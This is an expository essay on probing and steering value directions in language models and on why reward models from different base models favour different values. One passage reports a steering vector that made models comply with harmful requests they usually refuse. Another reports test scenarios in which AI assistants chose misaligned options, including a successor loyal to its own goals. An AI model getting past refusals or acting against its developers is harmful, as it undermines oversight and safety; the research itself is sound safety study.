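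The researchers should also ask the model what most people would choose, and fit a separate probe to its answers. The cruel character and most people disagree about the dog's dinner, so tasks like that one would show whether a probe tracks the character's preferences or the model's knowledge of what most people prefer.

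## What steering along a value direction shows

Suppose a probe finds a direction for remorse in a model's activations. Researchers add this direction while the model continues the dog story, and the narrator begins to apologise. It is tempting to conclude that the model uses a concept of remorse when it writes. The argument has four steps:

1. A probe along the direction predicts whether a narrator is sorry.
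2. Adding the direction makes the text more remorseful.
3. The direction therefore carries the concept of remorse, and not just something that tends to accompany it.
4. The model therefore relies on the direction when nobody is steering it.

The first two steps are measurements and the last two are inferences. Either inference can be wrong even if both measurements are sound, so the conclusions need different evidence.

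| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The direction affects the output | A larger effect than random directions of the same length have |
| The direction carries the named concept | Effects in new wordings and settings, and little effect on unrelated behaviour |
| The model normally uses the direction | A change in behaviour when researchers remove it, or shift it by no more than it naturally varies |

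Steering is more likely to succeed when the probe is good. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares 36 datasets, each about one behaviour. Steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer examples when the direction more clearly separated the activations for examples with and without the behaviour. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar correlation across several model families, but leaves open whether the models use that separation. There are exceptions, such as the accurate preference probe whose direction barely changed Qwen's choices between tasks when used for steering.

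### What theory grants

*All or None* defines a steering property that builds on relational linearity. If a yes-or-no question has that property, the log-odds of "yes" equal w·f(x) + b, so adding a vector v to f(x) should change them by w·v. To change the answer to one question and leave the others alone, v must satisfy

w₀·v ≠ 0, and wⱼ·v = 0 for every other question j.

Suppose f(x) has two coordinates. The probe for "Would most people call this wrong?" has weights (1, 1), and the probe for "Does the narrator regret it?" has weights (1, 0). Adding (0, 1) to f(x) raises the log-odds of "wrong" by 1 and doesn't affect regret. Adding (1, 1), the weights of the "wrong" probe, raises the log-odds of "wrong" by 2 but also raises those of regret by 1. The direction that best detects a concept may therefore be a poor choice for changing that concept alone.

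We can add a third question, "Is the narrator hostile?", with weights (0, 1). No vector can then change the answer about wrongness while keeping the other two answers fixed, because only the zero vector is perpendicular to both (1, 0) and (0, 1). In general, a steering vector exists exactly when w₀ isn't a weighted sum of the other questions' weights. The condition in *All or None* is too weak when there are several other questions, because it uses the union of their subspaces instead of the span. In this example, it wrongly implies that a vector exists.

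The definition applies the question's affine map to f(x) + v, but a transformer answers the question from its lower-layer activations for the story. Adding v to f(x) before asking the question would therefore leave the answer unchanged. The theory describes which changes would alter the probes' outputs, but only an experiment at an inner layer can show whether the network responds to them.

### Different vectors with the same effect

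Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that behaviour can't uniquely determine a steering vector, so successful steering may not single out one direction either. If researchers add a steering vector v, scaled by a small number α, to the activations at an inner layer, the next-token scores change by about αJv. The Jacobian matrix J describes how strongly each score depends on each activation. If a vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then J(v + n) = Jv, so steering with v + n has about the same effect as steering with v. All such vectors v + n form an equivalence class.

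For example, suppose that a layer has three activations and that the model scores two tokens.

| | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of "sorry" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score of "vet" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the vector n = (1, −1, 1) changes neither score. Adding v = (1, 0, 0) raises "sorry" by 1 and leaves "vet" unchanged. Adding v − n = (0, 1, −1) therefore has the same effect, although it is perpendicular to v. If one researcher steered with v and another with v − n, they would observe identical behaviour but could disagree completely about where the model represents remorse.

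But J varies from text to text, and two vectors are equivalent only if they have the same effect on every text. If, in another story, the score of "sorry" depends only on the first activation, v still raises it but (0, 1, −1) doesn't. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect J to have a large null space (the set of vectors it sends to zero) because a model's outputs vary along relatively few dimensions, but they don't measure the null space. A vocabulary has many more tokens than a layer has activations, so the null space could contain only the zero vector.

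Adding αv at the last layer changes the log-ratio between a token y and the pivot by αv·d(y), whatever the text. Under the diversity condition, the vectors d(y) span the space, so these changes determine v exactly. The ambiguity can therefore exist at the last layer only if the diversity condition fails. Inner layers need a separate argument.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also point out that the weights of the next layer can undo a change of coordinates at one layer. Changing both produces a different network with a different steering vector, so it doesn't show that two vectors are interchangeable in the same network.

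Their experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They extracted vectors for formality, politeness and humour, using 50 pairs of prompts per trait. They steered each model with the original vector, with a random vector perpendicular to it, and with the sum of the two. A formula based mainly on marker words scored the models' outputs from 0 to 1. Across ten random vectors per trait, the effects of the original vector and the sum differed negligibly, with an average Cohen's d of 0.08 on Qwen and 0.10 on Llama. The perpendicular vectors alone were 95.6% to 101.5% as effective as the original.

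These numbers don't fit the null-space explanation. A vector in the null space should have 0% efficacy on its own. If the perpendicular vector steered as well as the original, their sum should have about twice the effect. A simpler explanation is that none of the vectors moved the scores much. Suppose a text scores 0.88 without steering, 0.90 with the original vector and 0.89 with a random one. The ratio of the two steered scores is 99%, although the random vector had only half the effect. Scores in this range are plausible, since Venkatesh and Kurapath describe a difference of 0.022 in formality as less than 2.5%.

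There is better evidence that steering vectors aren't unique. Braun et al. (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types worked on average and none was clearly best, yet their vectors often pointed in different directions. The vectors may still share a component that produces the intended effect and differ in their side effects. Steering also often had the opposite effect on individual examples, so a positive average is weak evidence of how steering will affect any one text.

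### Assumptions that make the vector unique

Venkatesh and Kurapath give four assumptions, any of which could make a steering vector identifiable:

- **Independence.** The traits and activations meet the conditions for independent component analysis.
- **Sparsity.** The true vector has few nonzero coordinates, and researchers observe its effects on enough outputs.
- **Several environments.** The trait's signal stays the same across prompts, models or layers while misleading correlations change.
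- **Consistency across layers.** Known or estimable maps relate the vector at one layer to the vector at the next.

They leave a full test of these assumptions to later work. The independence assumption fits values poorly, since a remorseful narrator is also more likely to be honest. In the three-activation example, sparsity would select (1, 0, 0), the only equivalent vector with a single nonzero coordinate. But an equivalent network could store the same information in rotated coordinates, and sparsity would then select a different vector. Using several environments is more practical. For example, researchers could look for a remorse direction that works in stories about pets, money and broken promises.

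*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) obtains uniqueness by assuming that few concepts change at a time. The method starts from pairs of texts that differ in unknown concepts. One pair might differ only in the narrator's remorse, and another in whether the act is wrong and whether a vet appears. If the last layer represents concepts linearly, the difference between the two representations in a pair is Aδ, where δ lists the concept changes and A is a fixed matrix.

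A small network learns to encode each difference as a short list of numbers and to rebuild the difference linearly from that list. With no limit on how many numbers are nonzero, the code matches δ only up to an invertible linear map, so changing one number could change every concept. Requiring as few nonzero numbers as possible removes this ambiguity. When only remorse changes, the correct code has one nonzero number, while a code that blends remorse with wrongness has two. Joshi and colleagues prove that the best sparse code recovers the steering vectors up to order and scale.

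The theorem allows concepts to be correlated, which suits values. It requires at least as many dimensions as varying concepts, and changes that vary continuously. For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must together include changes in all the others. If remorse and honesty always changed together, the method couldn't separate them. Because the theorem assumes linear representation, it can help researchers find a value direction but can't show that one exists.

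### Steering judgments about abstract values

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied ten values, including equality, integrity, courage and patriotism, in six post-trained models: two from the Qwen3 family, two from Llama 3, Mistral-7B and Gemma2-9B. For each value they collected 800 short abstract passages, half of them about the value, and GPT-4o rated each word's relevance to it from 0 to 6. They trained linear probes to predict these ratings from a layer's activations.

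The probes transferred from abstract descriptions to concrete cases. In all six models, they gave higher scores to stories and reasoning about decisions when the text concerned the probe's own value than when it concerned one of the other nine. This is good evidence that the directions represent more than general goodness. But the ratings measure relevance, so a speech against patriotism could score as high as a speech in favour of it. The probes therefore show that the models recognise these values, but not that they endorse them.

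Zhang and colleagues added a probe's direction while the model read a text, then asked the model whether the text was related to the value or which of two actions it would take. On stories and decisions, the average probability of the value-relevant answer started near 50%, rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering. In one story, a baker gives soldiers an extra bun because his own son is serving. Qwen3-8B called the story unrelated to patriotism without steering and related after strong positive steering. On the abstract passages, the average stayed near 50% at every steering strength. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as "stable anchors" in the network.

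Their selection of texts offers a simpler explanation. They had removed the stories and decisions that a model was already nearly certain about, but most abstract passages were clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant. Suppose steering adds 2 to the log-odds of "yes" for every text.

| Probability of "yes" before steering | Probability after steering |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.999 | 0.9999 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 |

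An even mixture of the last two rows averages 0.50 before steering and 0.504 after it. The same internal change would therefore produce a large measured shift on the stories and almost none on the abstract passages. Zhang and colleagues observe that steering has less effect on the polarised passages, but to show that abstract values are harder to move, they would need to compare changes in log-odds or use abstract passages about which the models were equally unsure.

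It is also unclear what the vectors changed. When the model was asked whether a story related to the value, the value-relevant answer was always "yes". In the template for the generated decisions, the action that expressed the value was always option A. A vector that only made "yes" and "A" more likely would produce similar curves. In one story, ego rather than courage keeps a scientist going. The steered model called the story related to courage because it contrasts courage with ego. That answer could equally reflect a lower threshold for agreeing or a stronger representation of courage.

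Several controls could separate these explanations. Researchers could steer with random vectors of the same length, swap the order of the answers, or add the curiosity vector while asking about patriotism. Zhang and colleagues describe none of these controls in their main text.

### Values expressed with and without instructions

Han, Lim and colleagues tested effects beyond the target value more thoroughly in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2026). They compared the values a model expresses without instruction, which they call intrinsic, with those it expresses when instructed in a system prompt to prioritise a value. They used ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including benevolence, power, security and tradition.

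They took 26,334 questions from real conversations with chatbots and collected answers with and without the value prompts. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the target value. The value vector is the average activation for answers that expressed the value, minus the average for answers that didn't. They also removed from each vector the part parallel to the other, to test how much each depended on the other. The table gives the average increase in value scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct across the ten values and five languages.

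| Vector added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted vector kept 73% of its effect without the overlap between the two vectors, and the intrinsic vector kept 27%. Han and colleagues infer that prompted vectors contain more information beyond that overlap. In free answers, however, each vector kept about half its effect, so the difference depends on how researchers measure the value.

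The vectors also affected the model's behavior outside these tests. On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that records power-seeking and ethical violations, the power vector increased both and the benevolence vector reduced both. Steering at the chosen strength lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than five points, so the vectors were not merely disrupting the model.

The directions shared by the intrinsic and prompted vectors seem to capture much of the values' meaning. Han and colleagues found the strongest shared direction for each value. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with benevolence near universalism and opposite achievement. In a two-dimensional projection that kept 72.5% of the variance, the ten shared directions formed a similar pattern. Their match with the theory's four broad groups had an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, while the differences between the two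 kinds of vector did not reproduce the circle. One misleading cue could more easily explain a single steering effect than a pattern across ten values, but some of the pattern could come from vocabulary that related values share.

The parts that the intrinsic and prompted vectors didn't share affected style and obedience. With the shared part removed, 40% of word pairs in answers steered by intrinsic vectors were distinct, compared with 20% for prompted vectors. For achievement, the intrinsic vector favoured words such as "work" and "project", while the prompted one favoured "achievement" and "goals".

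Han and colleagues then subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each value. The ten differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.476, so they shared a component that wasn't specific to any one value. Adding the average difference made models follow instructions more readily in general, including instructions about grammatical gender in translations and harmful requests they would usually refuse. Han and colleagues report the effect on harmful requests in base models too, so post-training may not be its only source.

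A vector extracted by telling a model to be benevolent therefore represents some obedience as well as benevolence. A developer who added it to make a chatbot kinder might also make the chatbot easier to misuse. Tests of benevolence alone wouldn't reveal this, so checking whether a vector represents a concept also requires testing behaviour that the concept shouldn't affect.

### From an effect to ordinary use

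Even a vector that represents exactly the right concept may have little effect on what a model normally does. In an invented example, the activations contain two numbers that reflect the narrator's attitude, h₁ and h₂. For a sorry narrator, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0.1. For a gloating one, they are −2 and −0.1. The log-odds that the narrator apologises are h₁ + h₂.

| | Sorry narrator | Gloating narrator |
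|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 2.1 | −2.1 |
| Add 4 to h₂ | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Set h₂ to 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

A probe on h₂ is perfectly accurate, and adding 4 to h₂ raises the gloating narrator's probability of apologising from 11% to 87%. But removing h₂ makes almost no difference, because the model gets nearly all its information from h₁. Steering works only because it moves h₂ by 20 times the difference between the two narrators.

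Adding a vector therefore can't show that the model uses a direction unless the added amount stays within the direction's natural range. The main steering tests in both value studies add vectors. Han and colleagues also scaled up the activations of individual neurons, but this too tests what happens when a signal is unusually strong. In other studies, removal has given mixed results. Gemma's choices hardly changed when Gilg and colleagues removed their preference direction. Moral verdicts weakened when Liga and colleagues removed the output of a few attention heads, which is better evidence that the model uses what was removed.

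A removal test can also miss a direction that the model uses. Suppose the network stores remorse along two directions, and a later layer takes the larger of the two activations. If both are 2, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both changes the output. Researchers therefore need to remove all the directions from which a probe can still read the concept. As a control, they should separately remove the same number of random directions, since deleting a large part of the activations could damage almost any behaviour.

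Researchers can avoid unnaturally large shifts by taking the new coordinate from a paired text. They could write two versions of the dog story that differ only in whether the narrator is sorry, then replace the gloating version's coordinate along the supposed remorse direction with the sorry version's. In the example, replacing h₂ would move the gloating narrator's log-odds only from −2.1 to −1.9, while replacing h₁ would move them to 1.9. This would show which number the model relies on, even though probes read both perfectly.

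## Why different pretrained models favour different values

Chatbot developers usually start from an existing pretrained model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of starting model affects the chatbot's values, at least for models from the Llama and Gemma families. The choice would have no such effect if all good predictors shared one representation of value and acted on it in the same way.

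### "Freedom" or "love"

Christian and colleagues studied reward models. To build one, developers take a language model, usually a post-trained one, and train it on pairs of replies until it gives higher scores to the replies people preferred. They then train a chatbot to write replies that score well. A reward model should reflect the preferences in its training data, whichever language model it started from.

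The study tested ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. Half of its 54 prompts asked for the best thing ("What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?") and half asked for the worst. The models scored words from a list that psychologists had sorted into agency, which concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friendship"). On the "best" prompts, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The pattern reversed on the "worst" prompts, so the Llama models weren't just giving agency words high scores regardless of the question.

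The Gemma and Llama models both favour communion over agency, but the Gemma models do so more strongly. When Christian and colleagues searched the whole shared vocabulary for the ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Size may also contribute to the difference, because three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama models has more than 8 billion.

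A second word list covered the five moral foundations. Llama models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But only the result for care clearly reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher under both kinds of prompt, which looks more like a general tendency to score those words highly than a value.

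The split between agency and communion exists before any reward training. Christian and colleagues ranked 82 nouns by the log probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave them as answers, and found the split in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. The two models are close in size, so size is unlikely to explain it.

### The difference between two models as a reward

To compare two language models directly, Christian and colleagues treat one as if reward training had produced it from the other. Standard reward training starts from a model π₁ and looks for a model π₂ that earns a high reward r without moving too far from π₁. The best solution is

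π₂(y | x) = π₁(y | x) exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where β controls how far the model may move and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the implicit reward:

r(x, y) = (1/β) log [π₂(y | x)/π₁(y | x)] + c(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking. (The paper prints β where its definitions require 1/β, which changes only the scale.) With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, the words with the highest reward are those with the largest ratio of Llama's probability to Gemma's.

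This reward function, like the one Li and colleagues derived from a single model's scores, exists whether or not anybody has preferences, so it is best read as a description of how two models' predictions differ.

The raw log-ratio has a practical problem, which is that it can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever produce. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply it by the token's average probability under the two models. If p is the probability under the first model and q the probability under the second, the weighted score is

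½(p + q)(log q − log p).

The numbers below are invented.

| Answer | Gemma (p) | Llama (q) | Log-ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.02 | 0.40 | 3.00 | 0.63 |
| Love | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| A stray piece of code | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

The stray code is the biggest difference between the models by the raw log-ratio, but the weighting reduces its score almost to zero. As a check, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". On new prompts in the same format, those ten words had the ten highest weighted scores.

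They then applied the score to the real instruction-tuned models. Going from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest among the 85,517 shared tokens, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model. The gap grew with the size of the Gemma model and, with one exception, the size of the Llama model.

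That growth may come only from larger models answering with more certainty, not from their values differing more. If a larger Gemma puts nearly all its probability on "Love", almost none is left for "Freedom", and the gap widens even though Gemma ranks the two words in the same order as before.

### How much preference data closes the gap

The ten published reward models differ in many ways besides their starting point. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and data for both. One dataset, Skywork, has about 77,000 preference pairs. They also took subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, Unified Feedback.

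On Skywork, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first checkpoint. It narrowed early, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. Each model moved towards the other. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for words like "choice" and fell for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and fell for "accuracy".

The amount of data mattered much more than its source. Removing most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the Llama-based one at the largest amount of data tested. Two published reward models, which another group trained on more than 630,000 pairs, also differed markedly. Their training included a term that preserves the original model's ability to generate text,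 which may also have preserved its value preferences.

The starting model caused the difference between these runs, since everything else was the same. But the starting models had already been through instruction tuning, so the runs alone don't show that pretraining was the cause. The evidence for pretraining is that the log probabilities of the pretrained versions have the same split.

### Different text or different weights

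None of this contradicts the linear identifiability theorem, which assumes that two models make the same predictions. If they did, the log-ratio in the implicit reward would be zero for every answer. Developers train on different collections of text, so their models would make different predictions even if training were perfect.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes an extreme case, a set of small language models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Prompted with a period phrase about Jews in Galicia, one model continued with an antisemitic stereotype of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The evidence is only a few samples, but a model that predicts this corpus well has to reproduce its prejudices.

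Models with the same concepts can still make different predictions, though. Suppose two models represent every option by the same two numbers, one for how far it serves the narrator's own goals and one for how far it serves the narrator's relationships. Suppose also that the narrator has a free evening.

| Option | Own goals | Relationships | First model's score | Second model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
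| Finish a project | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Take the neighbor's dog to the vet | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first model gives goals double weight and the second gives relationships double weight. With a softmax over the two scores, the first picks the project 73% of the time and the second 27%. Any probe for either concept would transfer perfectly between them, yet they have opposite preferences. Models with linearly related representations can therefore make different predictions, since two models can share f but have different unembeddings g.

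Llama and Gemma may favour different values because they were trained on different text, which could have led them to weight shared concepts differently. Alternatively, one model may lack a linear representation of a concept that was too rare in its training text. Christian and colleagues compared the models' outputs rather than their activations, so their results fit either explanation.

Web corpora also may not differ enough to matter. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified samples of the training text for OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, which they chose because their corpora don't overlap. In every corpus, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones, and the corpora took very similar stances on eight policy issues. The stances in the data correlated at 0.88 with those the models expressed, and the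 link was already present in most of the base models. But if the corpora agree this closely, comparing each model with another model's corpus would probably give a high correlation too. The result is consistent with models picking up the general leaning of web text, but it does little to explain why one model differs from another.

### Adding and removing text

Experiments that change only the training text give much better evidence about causes. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compared four models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on that text with documents about AI, roughly 9% of the corpus, filtered out. For the other two, about 1% of the tokens came from added synthetic stories, articles and papers about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in the text added for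 one model and well in the text added for the other.

They then asked each model, as an AI assistant, to choose between a good option and a bad one. In one scenario, the assistant designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The table gives the percentage of bad choices.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
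|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The last row shows that a small amount of text can greatly change the conduct a base model chooses, even in scenarios that the added documents didn't cover. The third row is weaker evidence because choosing at random would give 50%, and the added documents had no effect on the other scenarios. After all four models had the same post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs still made fewer bad choices than the ordinary model (9% versus 34%).

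These documents describe how AIs act, not what people value. They may have changed the model's estimate of what a character called "an AI assistant" would do without changing its concept of deception, which would be a case of different weights. But the documents also explain why the AI rejected the alternative, so they could have taught the model new considerations. Tice and colleagues have released the models, so researchers could use a probe to help distinguish these explanations. They could train a deception probe on the ordinary model, fit a linear map between its activations and those of each other model on neutral text, and test the transferred probe on each one. If the probe works equally well on all of them, the models share the concept and differ in how they use it. If it fails on the filtered model, removing the documents probably removed part of the concept.

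*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, 2026) tested the same kinds of documents on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini, which was then given reasoning training with no safety component. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. On most tests of ordinary chat, documents about good and bad AIs had similar effects, and both did at least as well as no documents. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the results did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests another explanation, that both kinds of document make alignment more salient, which could help the model learn good behaviour later. On this view, the documents make the concept of alignment easier for the model to use but don't determine whether it behaves well or badly.

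*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training Claude on documents about the principles it should follow improved its behaviour as an agent, and that the improvement could survive later reinforcement learning.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to add a value that developers rarely train for. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that link concern for animals with good outcomes. The model scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning, against 40% for a version trained on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison was uneven because the documents supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens. Their advantage also disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning.

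The subject of the later examples seems to matter. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started from a similar model that scored 60.2%. Training on coding did not change the score significantly (65.2%), but training on general helpfulness cut it to 35.7%. They conclude that helpfulness training erodes the value. However, the score on the test's control questions also fell, by 33 points, so some of the drop may reflect a change in how the model answers questions in general.

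### Same knowledge, different choices

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence for different weights in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can either follow a charter, which allocates work by qualifications and fairness and never mentions price, or pick the cheapest crew. They trained copies of a base model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens of documents describing one kind of clerk or the other. They then gave the copies general instruction tuning and trained them on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter's choice was always also the cheapest crew.

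Like the behaviour of the cruel narrator and the bungling one, these examples fit two motives equally well, and the earlier documents determined which motive each model followed. When the motives conflicted, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the price-trained model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with decisions that favoured the opposite motive, these figures fell to 13% and 46%.

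The charter-trained model retained about as much knowledge of the charter as before and was about as likely to state a preference for rules over profit, but it traded the two off differently. Without the conflicting examples, it followed the charter even as doing so became more expensive, whereas with them it abandoned the charter more often as the cost rose. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, a Gemma 4 model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway, although it may have forgotten some of the rules.

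This is close to the example of the free evening, where the concepts stay the same and the weights change. Baines and colleagues compared the models' behaviour but not their activations, and most conditions had only one training run. *The Value Axis* (2026) adds some evidence from inside a model, about a direction in the activations that reflects whether the model is on the right track. Researchers used comparisons between words to train 50 copies of a model to prefer one word each. The preferred word moved up along this direction, even though nothing in the training referred to the direction. We would expect this if preference training changes where things fall on a scale that the model already has.

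How long an earlier preference lasts depends on the later training method. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on survey answers typical of different groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in controlled proportions. How far the trained models exaggerated the majority view in the data depended more on the training method than on the base model. The researchers then further trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had party preferences of different strengths. Supervised training on a roughly even mixture of answers removed the preference, however strong. Training on comparisons between answers, using the same mixture, left it almost unchanged. With comparisons, removing an extreme preference took a clear majority of examples from the other side. The reward models built on Llama and Gemma also learned from comparisons,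 which may partly explain why so much preference data failed to make them agree.
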